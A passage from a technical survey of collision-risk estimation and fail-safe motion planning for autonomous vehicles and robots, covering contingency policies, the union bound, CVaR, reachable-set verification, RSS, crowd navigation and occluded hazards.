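### Later decisions

The 18.1% figure assumes the car will complete the pass whatever happens. In practice the car replans, and after 4 s it will have more information about the oncoming traffic. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten it can still drop back then, safely and with no other drawback. Only the tenth case faces the later hazard, so the risk of starting to pass falls to 0.1 · 18.1%, or about 1.8%. This is less than half the risk of waiting, so starting to pass is again the safer choice.

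The new ranking could easily reverse. It depends on assuming that the cases in which the car cannot drop back are of average danger, but they may well be the ones with the heaviest traffic. If the risk in those cases is 40%, starting to pass carries a 4% risk, which is slightly worse than waiting. A head-on collision is also usually worse than a bump from behind. If it is more than about 2.2 times as harmful, waiting has the lower expected harm even if the risk of passing is only 1.8%.

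Althoff (2013), in *Safety Assessment for Motion Planning in Uncertain and Dynamic Environments*, gives an example with a more clear-cut result. A robot and a person approach each other in a corridor. The robot can keep to either side but can't predict which side the person will choose, so each of its two paths has a 50% chance of a collision. But the robot will detect which way the person goes before it has to choose a side, so it can take the other side and the risk is 0%.

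The two ways of calculating differ in the order of the steps:

- For fixed paths, average each path's risk over all the futures, then pick the path with the lowest average.
- With later choices, pick the lowest risk available in each future, then take the average.

The second result cannot be higher than the first. A planner should therefore evaluate a policy (a rule for what to do after each possible observation) instead of a single path. In the passing example, the policy is to start the pass and drop back at 4 s if the gap is closing.

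A policy can use only information that the vehicle will have. If the person in the corridor chooses a side too late for the robot to react, the risk is still 50%. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the planning problem as finding the best policy whose chance of staying safe is above a set level. They consider an exact solution intractable because the number of possible sequences of events grows too quickly. Planners therefore use a small tree of possible futures, in which the vehicle must act the same way in every branch until it can tell the branches apart.

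### Counting the same danger twice

The examples so far start from known hazard rates, but a forecast usually provides the probability that the vehicle and another object overlap at a given moment. If a planner treats each of these probabilities as the chance of a new collision, it counts the same danger many times.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a box is lying in the vehicle's path, and the vehicle would take 1 s to pass over the spot. The collision probability is 5%, however often the planner checks.

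| Checks during that second | Sum of the probabilities | Result if the checks are treated as independent | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 500% | 99.4% | 5% |

The sum is known as the union bound:

probability of a collision at any checked moment ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

The bound is always valid, but it can be far too high. Multiplying the chances of getting through each check is little better. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023) point out in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* that the collision probability estimated this way approaches 100% for every path as the checks get closer together. They consider it fair to treat the checks as independent for falling debris, which can strike at any moment, but not for a pillar whose position is fixed but uncertain.

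*Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (Frey, Steiner and How, 2020) measured the error with a simulated car among obstacles. In 50 plans designed to keep the risk below 10%, the average risk was 3.2%, estimated from 1,000 random simulations of each plan. The union bound overestimated the risk by an average of 48 percentage points. The paper's own method, which counts only the probability of entering a collision between one check and the next, overestimated it by an average of 0.6 points. It took about a third of a second, compared with 39 s for the simulations. Unlike the union bound, however, it can underestimate the risk, and its estimate was noticeably too low in 14% of the plans.

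In *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, Weiss and Behl (2025) use the survival formula, converting the overlap probability *P* at each moment into a hazard rate of *P*/(1 − *P*) and integrating it. On 446 overtaking manoeuvres from a Formula One simulator, the average error was 6.5 percentage points, compared with 39.8 for a version of the union bound and 45.0 for the independence assumption. The test evaluates only how the method adds up risk, because the forecasts were centred on the other car's actual motion.

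The conversion is a rule of thumb, because the method treats *P*/(1 − *P*), which has no units, as a rate per second. For the box, it gives a risk of 5.1% if the overlap lasts 1 s and 19% if the vehicle passes slowly and the overlap lasts 4 s, although the true risk is 5% in both cases. The conversion may therefore be less accurate for slow manoeuvres than for racing.

Adding probabilities across several objects causes a similar problem. If a vehicle has a 60% chance of hitting each of two objects, the sum is 120%, but the chance of hitting at least one is 84% if the two collision risks are independent. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (Steppich and Gerdts, 2026) avoids this by adding rates, which have no upper limit. The method assumes that the objects do not react to each other, which is often untrue in traffic.

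### Risk as a cost or a limit

A planner can treat the total as a cost and weigh it against delay and discomfort:

cost = delay + *w* · probability of a collision

The weight *w* is the number of seconds of delay worth accepting to avoid an otherwise certain collision. In the first version of the passing example, passing adds 14.2 percentage points of risk. If it saves 20 s, the planner will pass whenever *w* is below 141 s, which would be far too low a value for a head-on crash. The robot planner in *Finding the Easy Way Through* (2025) instead multiplies a trajectory's benefit by the probability that the robot survives. This removes the weight, but it treats a collision as no worse than losing that benefit.

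The second option is to set a limit, such as 1%, and choose the quickest plan that stays below it. Engineers call this a chance constraint. The limit has to apply to the whole trajectory, but as *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) notes, many planners limit the risk at each position separately. With 30 positions and a limit of 1% at each, the total risk can range from 1%, if the same uncertain object causes all of it, to 30%, if no two of the dangers can occur together.

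The union bound gives the planner a simple way to keep the total risk at the checked moments within a limit. The planner divides the allowed risk among the time steps and can give larger shares to the more dangerous ones. However, double counting makes it reject manoeuvres that are safe enough. With a limit of 10% and ten checks, it would refuse to drive past the box, although the true risk is 5%. Using fewer checks reduces the double counting, but the planner can then miss a collision that happens between two checks.

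### The average over the worst outcomes

A third option is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst outcomes. The planner simulates *N* futures, gives each a harm score, and averages the highest scores:

CVaR = average of the ⌈*αN*⌉ highest scores

Here *α* is the fraction of outcomes that count as the worst. Suppose one manoeuvre scores 0 in 18 simulated futures and 10 in two others, while a second manoeuvre scores 2 in all 20. The first has the better average, 1 against 2. But if *α* is 10%, the first has a CVaR of 10 and the second has a CVaR of 2, so the planner chooses the second.

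When *α* is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and when *α* is so small that only one simulated future counts, it is the worst case. Values in between are a compromise between the average, which can hide a rare disaster, and the worst case, which can stop a robot because of one freak simulation.

CVaR is less useful when the only outcomes are "collision" and "no collision". With *α* at 10%, any manoeuvre with a collision probability of 10% or more gets the maximum score, so probabilities of 18% and 60% get the same score. Planners therefore tend to apply CVaR to a quantity that varies by degree, such as how close the vehicle comes to other objects.

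The worst simulated futures are also only as realistic as the forecaster that produced them. If the forecaster never simulates a driver who swerves across the road, that driver won't be in the worst 10%. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) warns that the CVaR of the predicted clearance does not certify safety, and corrects that value using conformal prediction. Steppich and Gerdts decided against using CVaR, partly because simulating enough futures may take too long for a moving vehicle.

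### RCSP: choosing by the worst outcomes

Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, used CVaR to stop robots from entering a narrow passage that a moving object is about to close. At each step, the planner works as follows:

1. It keeps several simple models of how nearby objects might move, such as standing still, moving fast or giving way, and a weight for each.
2. It raises the weights of the models that best predicted the latest observation.
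3. It samples possible futures from the models according to their weights.
4. It simulates each available combination of speed and turning rate in every sampled future, and records the robot's progress and its most dangerous moment.
5. It picks the combination with the highest value of average progress − *λ* · CVaR, where *λ* sets the importance of danger.
6. A safety filter checks the command with a short simulation and can replace it if the clearance would be too small.

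Han and Zhu ran each version 60 times in simulated bottlenecks:

| Version | Reached the goal | Collided | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 100% | 0% | 536 ms |
| Weights never updated | 100% | 0% | 429 ms |
| Ordinary average instead of CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% | 428 ms |
| CVaR without the safety filter | 18.3% | 46.7% | 408 ms |
| Planner in the style of the dynamic window | 0% | 100% | 21 ms |

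The results support planning on sampled futures, but they provide little evidence about CVaR itself. Replacing the ordinary average with CVaR resulted in one fewer collision in 60 runs, which could easily be chance. The filter made a much larger difference, but it was probably not sufficient alone, since another planner with similar safety constraints but no sampled futures collided in 92% of runs.

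In a second simulator, adding the filter to a standard navigation system, without the CVaR planner, raised its success rate from 53% to 97%. On DynaBARN, a public benchmark for robots among moving obstacles, the full planner succeeded in 80% of runs, while a well-maintained version of the dynamic window reached 97%. The dynamic window version that failed every time in the table was Han and Zhu's own imitation, so that comparison may be too favourable to RCSP. The planner is also slow, taking about half a second to decide, during which a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 75 cm.

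### Driving risk fields

Some planners use a driving risk field instead of calculating collision probabilities. The field assigns a number to every point around the vehicle. In *DRIFT* (2026), for example, this number is never negative, changes over time, and is higher where the vehicle should take more care. A planner can add up the numbers along each candidate trajectory and choose the trajectory with the lowest total. This takes little computing, and if the field is smooth, the planner can work out which way to shift a trajectory to lower its total.

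The numbers are not probabilities, even when they lie between 0 and 1. The field in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) combines terms for obstacles, lane position, the edge of the road and passenger comfort, so an uncomfortable drive along an empty road can have a high total. Engineers also choose how much each term counts, and doubling every term would double the totals without changing the chance of a crash.

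Some risk fields are closer to probabilities than others. *STRAP* (2025) describes a 2020 field that multiplies a driver's subjective probability of being at a point by the consequences of a crash there, which resembles expected harm. *From Cues to Horizons* (2026) combines a field based on how near other vehicles are now with one based on how close they are expected to come and how soon. When a car cuts in, the first field can still be moderate when the second is already high.

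A planner can use a risk field to rank trajectories by their total risk, but it cannot compare those totals with a collision probability limit such as 1%. Zeng and colleagues say that the risk maps in their planner do not contain calibrated collision probabilities. To convert a total into a probability, an engineer would have to count how many trajectories with similar totals ended in a collision. Because collisions are rare, this would take a very large number of trajectories.

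### How far ahead to count

In the original passing example, the dangerous part begins after 4 s. A planner that counts only the first 4 s gives passing a risk of 0% and waiting a risk of 2.0%, so it wrongly ranks passing as safer, as it would if it used only the present scene. The ranking reverses once the horizon is longer than about 4.4 s.

Even 8 s may be too short for a fair comparison. By then, the passing car is ahead of the lorry, but the waiting car is still behind it. If the waiting car then passes under the same conditions, its total risk is 21.3%, higher than if it had passed immediately. Waiting helps only if the car later finds a better gap or gives up on passing. The planner should therefore follow both choices until they bring the vehicle to a similar position, or add an estimate of the remaining risk to each.

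Long horizons have their own problem, because forecasts become vague. Suppose a planner forecasts an object's sideways position as a bell curve, and a collision happens if the object is within 2 m of the vehicle's path. It compares a path through the middle of the forecast with another 10 m to the side:

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Risk on the path through the middle | Risk on the path 10 m away |
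|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 95% | 0% |
| 4 m | 38% | 2% |
| 20 m | 8% | 7% |

With the vaguest forecast, the first path seems much safer than before, even though nothing has changed except that the forecast is less certain. The two paths also seem almost equally risky. Althoff describes objects in such forecasts as being "everywhere and nowhere".

How quickly a forecast should spread depends on the object. In an early version of the method in *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving* (Puphal, Probst and Eggert, 2023), the forecast for every car widened at the same rate, so even a car waiting at a junction seemed to be a danger to crossing traffic. They then made the spread grow with speed, which kept the forecast for a stationary car narrow.

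Many planners simply stop counting at a fixed horizon. Eggert and Puphal instead reduce the weight of late risks gradually, using an escape rate *k*. This is the chance per second that something makes the forecast invalid before the predicted collision, such as a driver braking. The total becomes

risk = ∫ *h*(*t*) · *S*(*t*) · e^(−*kt*) d*t*

where *S* still counts only collisions. With *k* = 0.2 per second, the risk of passing in the example falls from 18.1% to 5.7%, and that of waiting from 3.9% to 2.0%. Waiting still looks safer. But if *k* is above about 0.54 per second, which means that forecasts last less than 1.9 s on average, passing looks safer again.

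An escape rate is a rough substitute for evaluating a policy. People can reasonably be expected to often avoid a collision predicted for 8 s from now, but a single rate discounts late risk equally for every manoeuvre, even though a car in the oncoming lane has fewer ways to avoid a collision than one waiting behind a lorry. A wrong forecast can also miss a real collision as easily as it can predict a false one. A planner should therefore discount late risks only to the extent that the vehicle will still have a way to avoid them.

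## Keeping an escape manoeuvre available

Some planners let a vehicle start the next piece of a plan only after checking that it will have an escape manoeuvre available at the end of that piece. For a car, this is often braking to a stop in its own lane. The car rarely needs to do this, because by the time it reaches the end of the piece, the planner has usually found another one that also ends with an escape manoeuvre available.

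### From one planning cycle to the next

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, replans every half second and can brake at 5 m/s². Each plan consists of half a second of normal driving, which takes 7.5 m, followed by a full stop, which takes 22.5 m. The planner approves the plan only if all 30 m will stay clear for as long as the car needs them.

While the car drives the first 7.5 m, the planner looks for a new plan of the same kind. If it finds one, the car switches to it and doesn't brake. If it finds none, perhaps because a lorry has begun to pull out ahead, the car finishes the old plan and stops. The planner checked the stop before the lorry moved, so stopping is still safe only if the check allowed for the lorry pulling out.

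Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, present this as a proof by induction:

1. At the start, the vehicle is standing in a safe place, so it can escape by staying there.
2. In each later cycle, it is following a plan that the planner has checked. If the planner approves a new plan in time, the vehicle switches to it. Otherwise it completes the old plan, including the escape manoeuvre.
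3. In both cases it is still following a checked plan in the next cycle, so step 2 applies again.

The argument holds for a drive of any length, even though each plan reaches only a few seconds ahead, so it is a practical answer to Fraichard's demand for an unlimited horizon.

If a plan is free of collisions, the planner only needs to find an escape from its last state. *Safe Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Petti and Fraichard, 2005) proved that if the last state of such a plan is not an inevitable collision state, none of the earlier states is one either. From any earlier point, the vehicle can follow the rest of the plan and then use the escape at the end. In simulations for *Partial Motion Planning Framework for Reactive Planning within Dynamic Environments*, also by Petti and Fraichard, the planner tried three escapes from each new state: braking while steering left, braking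 while steering right, and braking with the wheel held still. It discarded the state if all three led to a collision.

#### Which escape to check

Nobody can check every possible manoeuvre, so planners try a few. Bekris, in *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States*, lists braking, matching the velocity of a moving object and, for aircraft, flying in circles. If one of them works, the state is safe. Otherwise the planner rejects the state, even though an untried manoeuvre might have worked. Trying more manoeuvres reduces needless rejections but takes more computing. Bekris points out that a slow planner also takes longer to respond to new sensor data, so a method with a stronger guarantee can be less safe in practice.

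A gentler escape manoeuvre is more comfortable but makes the planner reject more plans. From 15 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² takes 3.75 s and 28 m, while braking at 2 m/s² takes 7.5 s and 56 m. The forecast has to cover the extra time, in which other road users could do much more. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) used 4 m/s² as a compromise.

#### What the proof assumes

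The proof holds only if:

- the vehicle starts in a safe state;
- its sensors detect every object that matters;
- the forecast includes whatever those objects really do until the escape is over;
- the vehicle can carry out the escape, which depends on its brakes and the grip of the road;
- the vehicle can safely remain in the state where the escape ends.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses the same argument and states the first and third of these explicitly. The proof can still hold if the planner stops working. In Pek, Koschi and Althoff's *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, a separate memory stores the last approved escape so that the car can still carry it out. The condition about the forecast is probably the hardest to meet on public roads.

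### Checking against everything others could do

One way to meet that condition is to calculate everything other road users could do, rather than predict what they will do. The result is a reachable set, which contains all the places an object could occupy at a given time, within stated limits on its motion. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated a check based on reachable sets in test drives.

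The version by Pek and colleagues starts with four limits. Other road users can accelerate and brake only up to a maximum, do not reverse in their lane, stop accelerating at a set speed, and change lanes only into lanes with the same direction of travel. From these limits the software calculates which parts of the road each of them could occupy during each short interval. It does the same for the car itself, allowing for sensor noise and for small departures from its planned path. The plan passes if

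*O*₍car₎(*t*) ∩ *O*₍others₎(*t*) = ∅ for every *t* up to the end of the escape

where *O* is the occupied area. In words, the two areas must never overlap.

Suppose a 5 m long car is driving at 12 m/s towards a person standing 2 m to the side of its path. Pek and Althoff assume that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s², so this person needs at least √(2 · 2/0.6) ≈ 2.6 s to reach the path. The car brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 s, so it needs 21.6 m to stop.

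| Distance to the person | Time until the car is fully past | Plan to drive past | Plan to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 2.9 s | Fails | Passes |
| 21.6 m | 2.2 s | Passes | Only just passes |

At 30 m, the planner cannot guarantee that the car will get past before the person could step out. But it can approve another 0.7 s of driving followed by a stop. If the person hasn't moved after those 0.7 s, the car is 21.6 m away and the planner can now approve driving past, so the car never has to slow down. If the person has started to walk, the car may have to stop, but it still has room to do so.

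This is why Pek and colleagues check only the first part of the intended plan, together with an escape manoeuvre. The intended plan can assume that other road users will do what is most likely. The worst case affects how the car drives only when time to react is running out.

The result depends heavily on the limits assumed for the person's acceleration and speed. At 0.6 m/s², a person takes 2.3 s to reach a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, which seems slow for someone stepping into the road in a hurry. If the person could accelerate at 2 m/s² up to a speed of 2 m/s, they would reach the path after 1.5 s, and driving past would fail at both distances.

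#### Tests on a real car

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW, and the car avoided a collision in all of them. In one experiment, they replaced the normal planner with one that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. It drove the car towards a foam dummy vehicle at about 10 m/s without reacting. The checker let it continue until the last safe moment, then stopped the car just in front of the dummy. In another experiment, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder, which remained a safe option slightly longer than braking.

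They also applied the checker to recordings of a person driving the BMW on a 17 km route near Munich. Out of four drives, they analysed the one with the most interventions. The checker approved 6,056 of 6,157 situations, or 98.4%. They examined the other 101 by hand:

| Reason for the failed check | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Yes |
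| The car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| The software lacked the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The program that calculates escapes found none | 14 | No |
| A vehicle ahead drove off the mapped area | 7 | No |

The drives lasted about 23 minutes each, so 101 failures average one every 14 s, although several in a row can belong to one incident. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff expect that passengers would not have noticed it immediately. But they ran the checker after the drives, so the recordings cannot show how traffic would have responded to the interventions.

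In 2020 Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published a fuller version of the method in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, an account by the Technical University of Munich, the software looks three to six seconds ahead. In simulations based on recorded Munich traffic, it prevented accidents without making the car drive worse.

#### Checking a language model's decisions

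Because the checker tests only the finished plan, it also works with planners that nobody can verify directly. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, had the language model GPT-4o rank actions such as accelerating or changing lanes. The car took the first action that passed the check, or an emergency manoeuvre if none did. They compared reachable sets with a forecast in which every vehicle keeps its speed, running each version 30 times on each of three simulated motorways:

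| Motorway | No collision, constant-speed forecast | No collision, reachable sets | Distance, constant-speed forecast | Distance, reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lanes, lighter traffic | 83% | 100% | 114 m | 114 m |
| Four lanes, denser traffic | 73% | 100% | 94 m | 89 m |
| Five lanes, denser traffic | 83% | 100% | 99 m | 86 m |

Using reachable sets prevented every collision and reduced the distance covered by at most 12%. Part of the difference from the constant-speed version may be due to look-ahead time, which was 3 s for that version and only 1.6 s with reachable sets. The runs were also short, at 6 s.

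When Lin and colleagues added traffic rules, such as keeping a safe distance, to the reachable-set check, the car covered 16% to 25% less distance and spent about a quarter of the time in its emergency manoeuvre. This was largely because most runs began with the vehicles too close together. The check took 33 ms on average, while GPT-4o took 5.6 s to answer.

A faster safety check can also run earlier, before a plan is chosen. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) calculates reachable sets for every candidate plan while the vehicle moves, so safety can influence the choice.

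### Plans that branch

A vehicle that switches suddenly from its normal plan to an escape manoeuvre may brake or swerve harshly. A branching plan avoids this by working out both together, using a small tree of possible futures like those described earlier, so that both start with the same segment.

Suppose a car is about to turn left across oncoming traffic. It is travelling at 8 m/s and is 24 m from the edge of the oncoming lane. A second car is coming the other way at 15 m/s, 52.5 m from the point where the paths cross, with its right indicator on. Its driver may be about to enter a car park just before the junction, or may have forgotten to turn the indicator off and be going straight on.

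If the second car goes straight on, it reaches the crossing point after 3.5 s. At a steady speed, the turning car would be in the lane from 3 s to 4 s, so they would collide. The turning car can brake at 4 m/s² and needs 8 m to stop. Its planner can therefore use this plan:

- **For the first 2 s:** continue at 8 m/s, until the car is 8 m from the oncoming lane.
- **If the other car has slowed down:** complete the turn.
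- **If the other car is still doing 15 m/s:** brake and stop at the edge of the lane.

The delay gives the planner time to find out what the other driver is doing. If that driver is going to enter the car park 40 m ahead at 5 m/s, braking at 3 m/s², they have to start braking within 0.4 s. After 2 s the car would have slowed from 15 m/s to about 10 m/s, which is easy to detect. Even if it then went straight on at 10 m/s, it would be 5 m short of the crossing point when the turning car left the lane. If the driver accelerated again, that margin could disappear, so a planner using reachable sets might wait longer.

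A planner that considered only the most likely future might start the turn without keeping room to stop, as happened in the Cruise crash. With a single plan that suited both futures, the car would have to slow down at once and reach the lane after about 4 s, when the other car had gone. Branching saves only a second here, but it would save more if there were a line of cars that might each turn off. It also makes safety depend less on the forecast's probabilities, because the car can stop even if the less likely future occurs.

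The shared segment must end before the last chance to stop. If the car took 0.5 s to respond, it would have to decide after 1.5 s, when the other car would have slowed only to about 12 m/s.

#### Branching on a motorway

In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used two branches that are identical for the first 0.4 s. The main branch uses a single forecast for each nearby vehicle, while the escape branch must avoid the vehicles' reachable sets. These sets start small, allowing for acceleration or braking of at most 0.2 m/s². When a driver exceeds the current limits, the planner enlarges that driver's set.

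The test scene came from recorded motorway traffic. A car began to cut across the lanes, paused, then continued just as the automated car approached. Yang and colleagues ran each planner 33 times with slightly different starting distances and sensor noise:

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Smallest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast in both branches | 27% | 0.3 m | 19.9 m/s |
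| Escape branch avoids large fixed sets (up to 3 m/s²) | 0% | 6.5 m | 15.8 m/s |
| Escape branch avoids learned sets | 0% | 1.5 m | 19.3 m/s |
| Learned sets without branching | 0% | 5.6 m | 14.3 m/s |

With learned sets and branching together, the planner was almost as fast as the one that collided. The last row comes from an older planner with a different solver, so branching may not explain all of that difference.

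The result depends on drivers revealing their habits early enough. If a driver who has been steady brakes hard, the car's set of expected behaviours will be too small to include the braking. Yang and colleagues note that their method matches a worst-case analysis only if the sets include the worst behaviour from the start, which would bring back much of the speed loss. Every run also used the same cut-in, which is not enough to establish a low collision rate.

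### Control barrier functions

Instead of checking a complete escape, a controller can limit how quickly the vehicle uses up its safety margin. A control barrier function is a quantity *h* that is positive while the vehicle is safe, such as its clearance from an obstacle. For a vehicle whose state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*, *u*) under a command *u*, the controller may use only commands that satisfy

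∇*h* · *f*(*x*, *u*) + ∂*h*/∂*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* sets how fast the margin may shrink. For a fixed obstacle the term ∂*h*/∂*t* is zero, and for a moving one it is the change in *h* that the obstacle causes by itself. If a robot drives straight towards an obstacle that is approaching at speed *w*, the rule becomes *v* ≤ *αh* − *w*. With *α* = 0.5 per second and 10 m of clearance, the robot may do 5 m/s towards a fixed obstacle, but only 2 m/s towards one approaching at 3 m/s. Once the clearance is less than 6 m, it has to back away. The guarantee fails if the vehicle cannot follow any command that satisfies the rule, as happened to the drone whose safety filter had too little acceleration available. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) applies such a filter to a learned driving planner, and its tests include 68 scenes in which the planner alone always crashes.

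### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

For common situations such as following another car, a fixed formula can replace a full check. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, published a set of such formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The minimum distance to the car in front is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *v*₍front₎²/2*B*

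or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the following car, *ρ* its response time, *a* its greatest acceleration during that time, and *b* the braking it will then apply at least. *B* is the hardest braking expected from the car in front. The formula covers the case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the following car is still accelerating.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 3 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s²:

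| Part of the formula | Distance |
|---|---|
| Travel at 20 m/s during the response time | 10.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating to 21.5 m/s | 0.4 m |
| Braking from 21.5 m/s at 4 m/s² | 57.8 m |
| Minus the front car's braking distance | −25.0 m |
| Minimum distance | 43.2 m |

This is a headway of 2.2 s. Pek and Althoff use a corresponding formula that leaves out the acceleration and gives 35 m. The following car's braking makes a larger difference. If the car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the RSS distance falls to 24 m. A longer distance is safer but gives other drivers more room to cut in, after which the car has to drop back again.

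#### Oncoming traffic

When two cars approach each other, both have to stop, so RSS adds their stopping distances:

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/2*b*₁ + *v*₂*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₂ + *aρ*)²/2*b*₂

The first car is in its correct lane and the second is on the wrong side of the road. Under RSS, the second car is expected to brake harder, so *b*₂ is larger than *b*₁. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, *b*₁ is 4 m/s² and *b*₂ is 6 m/s², the first needs 68 m to stop and the second needs 49 m, a total of 117 m.

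The rule would forbid some overtaking manoeuvres that would succeed. In the most favourable version of the overtaking example, both approaching cars travel at 25 m/s and the pass ends with 100 m to spare. With the values above, the minimum distance at that speed is 172 m. The cars reach it after 6.6 s, which is 1.4 s before the pass is complete. A car that followed RSS would have to brake at that point, so its planner should not start the pass.

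#### What counts as reasonable

RSS also includes more general principles, such as not cutting in recklessly and allowing for other drivers who fail to give way when they should. The formulas prevent collisions if everyone keeps to the assumed limits and responds as required. They do not cover an oncoming driver who never brakes, like the one who hit the Waymo taxi in Los Angeles.

The engineering association IEEE addressed these limits in its standard 2846, published in 2022. For a set of common driving situations, the standard lists the assumptions about other road users that developers have to consider in a safety model, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but it does not set their values. One manufacturer could assume maximum braking of 6 m/s² for the car in front, and another 8 m/s². With the other values unchanged, the first manufacturer's cars would keep a gap of 35 m at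 20 m/s, and the second's would keep 43 m. The standard makes this difference easier to detect, but someone still has to decide which value is reasonable.

### When no move is safe

The wider the range of actions assumed possible for others, the harder it is to find any safe plan. In the pedestrian example, suppose the person could reach the car's path in 1.5 s. At 12 m/s, the car can be sure of getting past in time only if it is within 13 m, but it needs 21.6 m to stop. Between those distances it can do neither, so it must not enter that stretch at this speed. With the same brakes, no other steady speed removes the gap, so the car would have to stop for everyone who stood 2 m from its path and wait for them to leave.

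Once a crowd is dense enough, a robot's planner judges every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in their 2010 paper *Unfreezing the Robot*. They argued that better forecasts of each person's path would not be enough, because people who walk close together may leave no gap until the robot approaches and they make room for it.

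*Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015) recommends that designers settle for a weaker guarantee, such as passive safety, and state the conditions under which it holds.

Greater caution can reduce collisions but leave more routes unfinished. In a test in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), when the planner no longer received credit for making progress, collisions on 36 simulated routes fell from 10 to 2, but completed routes fell from 22 to 15. Collisions per kilometre fell by three quarters, so the improvement did not come only from driving less. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) argues that researchers should always report how often a system uses its escape manoeuvres along with its collision rate, because a robot that stops constantly is not useful.

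#### Assuming that others obey the law

Pek and Althoff avoid most freezing by assuming that other road users behave legally. An oncoming car's reachable set then stays on its own side of the road, so two cars can pass each other on an ordinary street. If a road user breaks a rule, the software drops the assumption for them and calculates a larger set.

This could have helped in the Uber crash, where the system made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Once the woman was in the road, a larger reachable set would probably have made the car brake in time. But the correction comes only after the violation begins, which may be too late if an oncoming car swerves.

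The guarantee is therefore partly about blame. Pek and Althoff write that if a collision occurs, they can prove that another road user broke the traffic rules. That proof matters in court and for certification, but it does not protect the passengers. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS because other people may not follow its common-sense rules. Their own method has a similar weakness, although it can adjust when it detects a violation.

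#### Counting on cooperation

Trautman and Krause's solution was to predict the movements of the robot and the people around it together. In their model, people make room for the robot as they do for each other, so it can head for a gap that has not opened yet. This is dangerous if someone does not notice the robot or expects it to give way. If the model overestimates how much people will cooperate, the robot can push into them. People who learn that the robot always stops may also step in front of it more often.

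A planner can limit this danger by relying on cooperation only while it still has an escape manoeuvre. Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s meets a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s in a narrow corridor, 4 m away. If the robot brakes at 1 m/s², it travels 0.5 m in the 1 s it takes to stop, and the person covers 1.4 m in that time. The robot can therefore keep going for almost 0.9 s, until the gap is 1.9 m, and still stop before they touch. If the person has moved aside by then, the robot continues; otherwise it brakes.

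In a dense crowd, people are often within 1.9 m of the robot from the start, so the robot has to slow down until it can stop in the space available. At 0.3 m/s it stops in 0.3 s, during which the person covers 0.42 m and the robot less than 5 cm, so a gap of half a metre is enough. The robot can still edge forward to show that it is trying to pass, but at that speed crossing the crowd takes more than three times as long.

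## Hazards hidden from view

Even if a planner always keeps an escape manoeuvre that avoids everyone it has detected, the vehicle can still hit someone it hasn't detected. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* cites three Waymo collisions of this kind from 2023 and 2024. In San Francisco, Waymo vehicles hit a car that had been hidden behind a city bus and a cyclist who had been hidden behind a delivery truck. In Phoenix, an SUV in the next lane blocked the view of a car turning left. Only minor injuries were reported.

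Most forecasters predict the movements of objects the sensors have already detected, so forecasting alone does not solve this problem. If a child is standing behind a parked van, both the present scene and the forecast can look clear. The planner therefore has to distinguish space the sensors have found empty from space they cannot observe. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues) defines the hidden area as every part of the map that is outside the sensors' view and not filled by a known object. The planner then needs a way to represent what might come out of that area.

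### Driving slowly enough to stop

The simplest precaution is to drive slowly enough to stop for anyone who steps out. If a person could appear in the car's path at distance *d*, the stopping distance must be no longer than *d*:

*v* · *t* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*

Here *v* is the car's speed, *t* its response time and *a* its deceleration. Multiplying by 2*a* gives *v*² + 2*atv* − 2*ad* ≤ 0, and solving for the highest permitted speed gives

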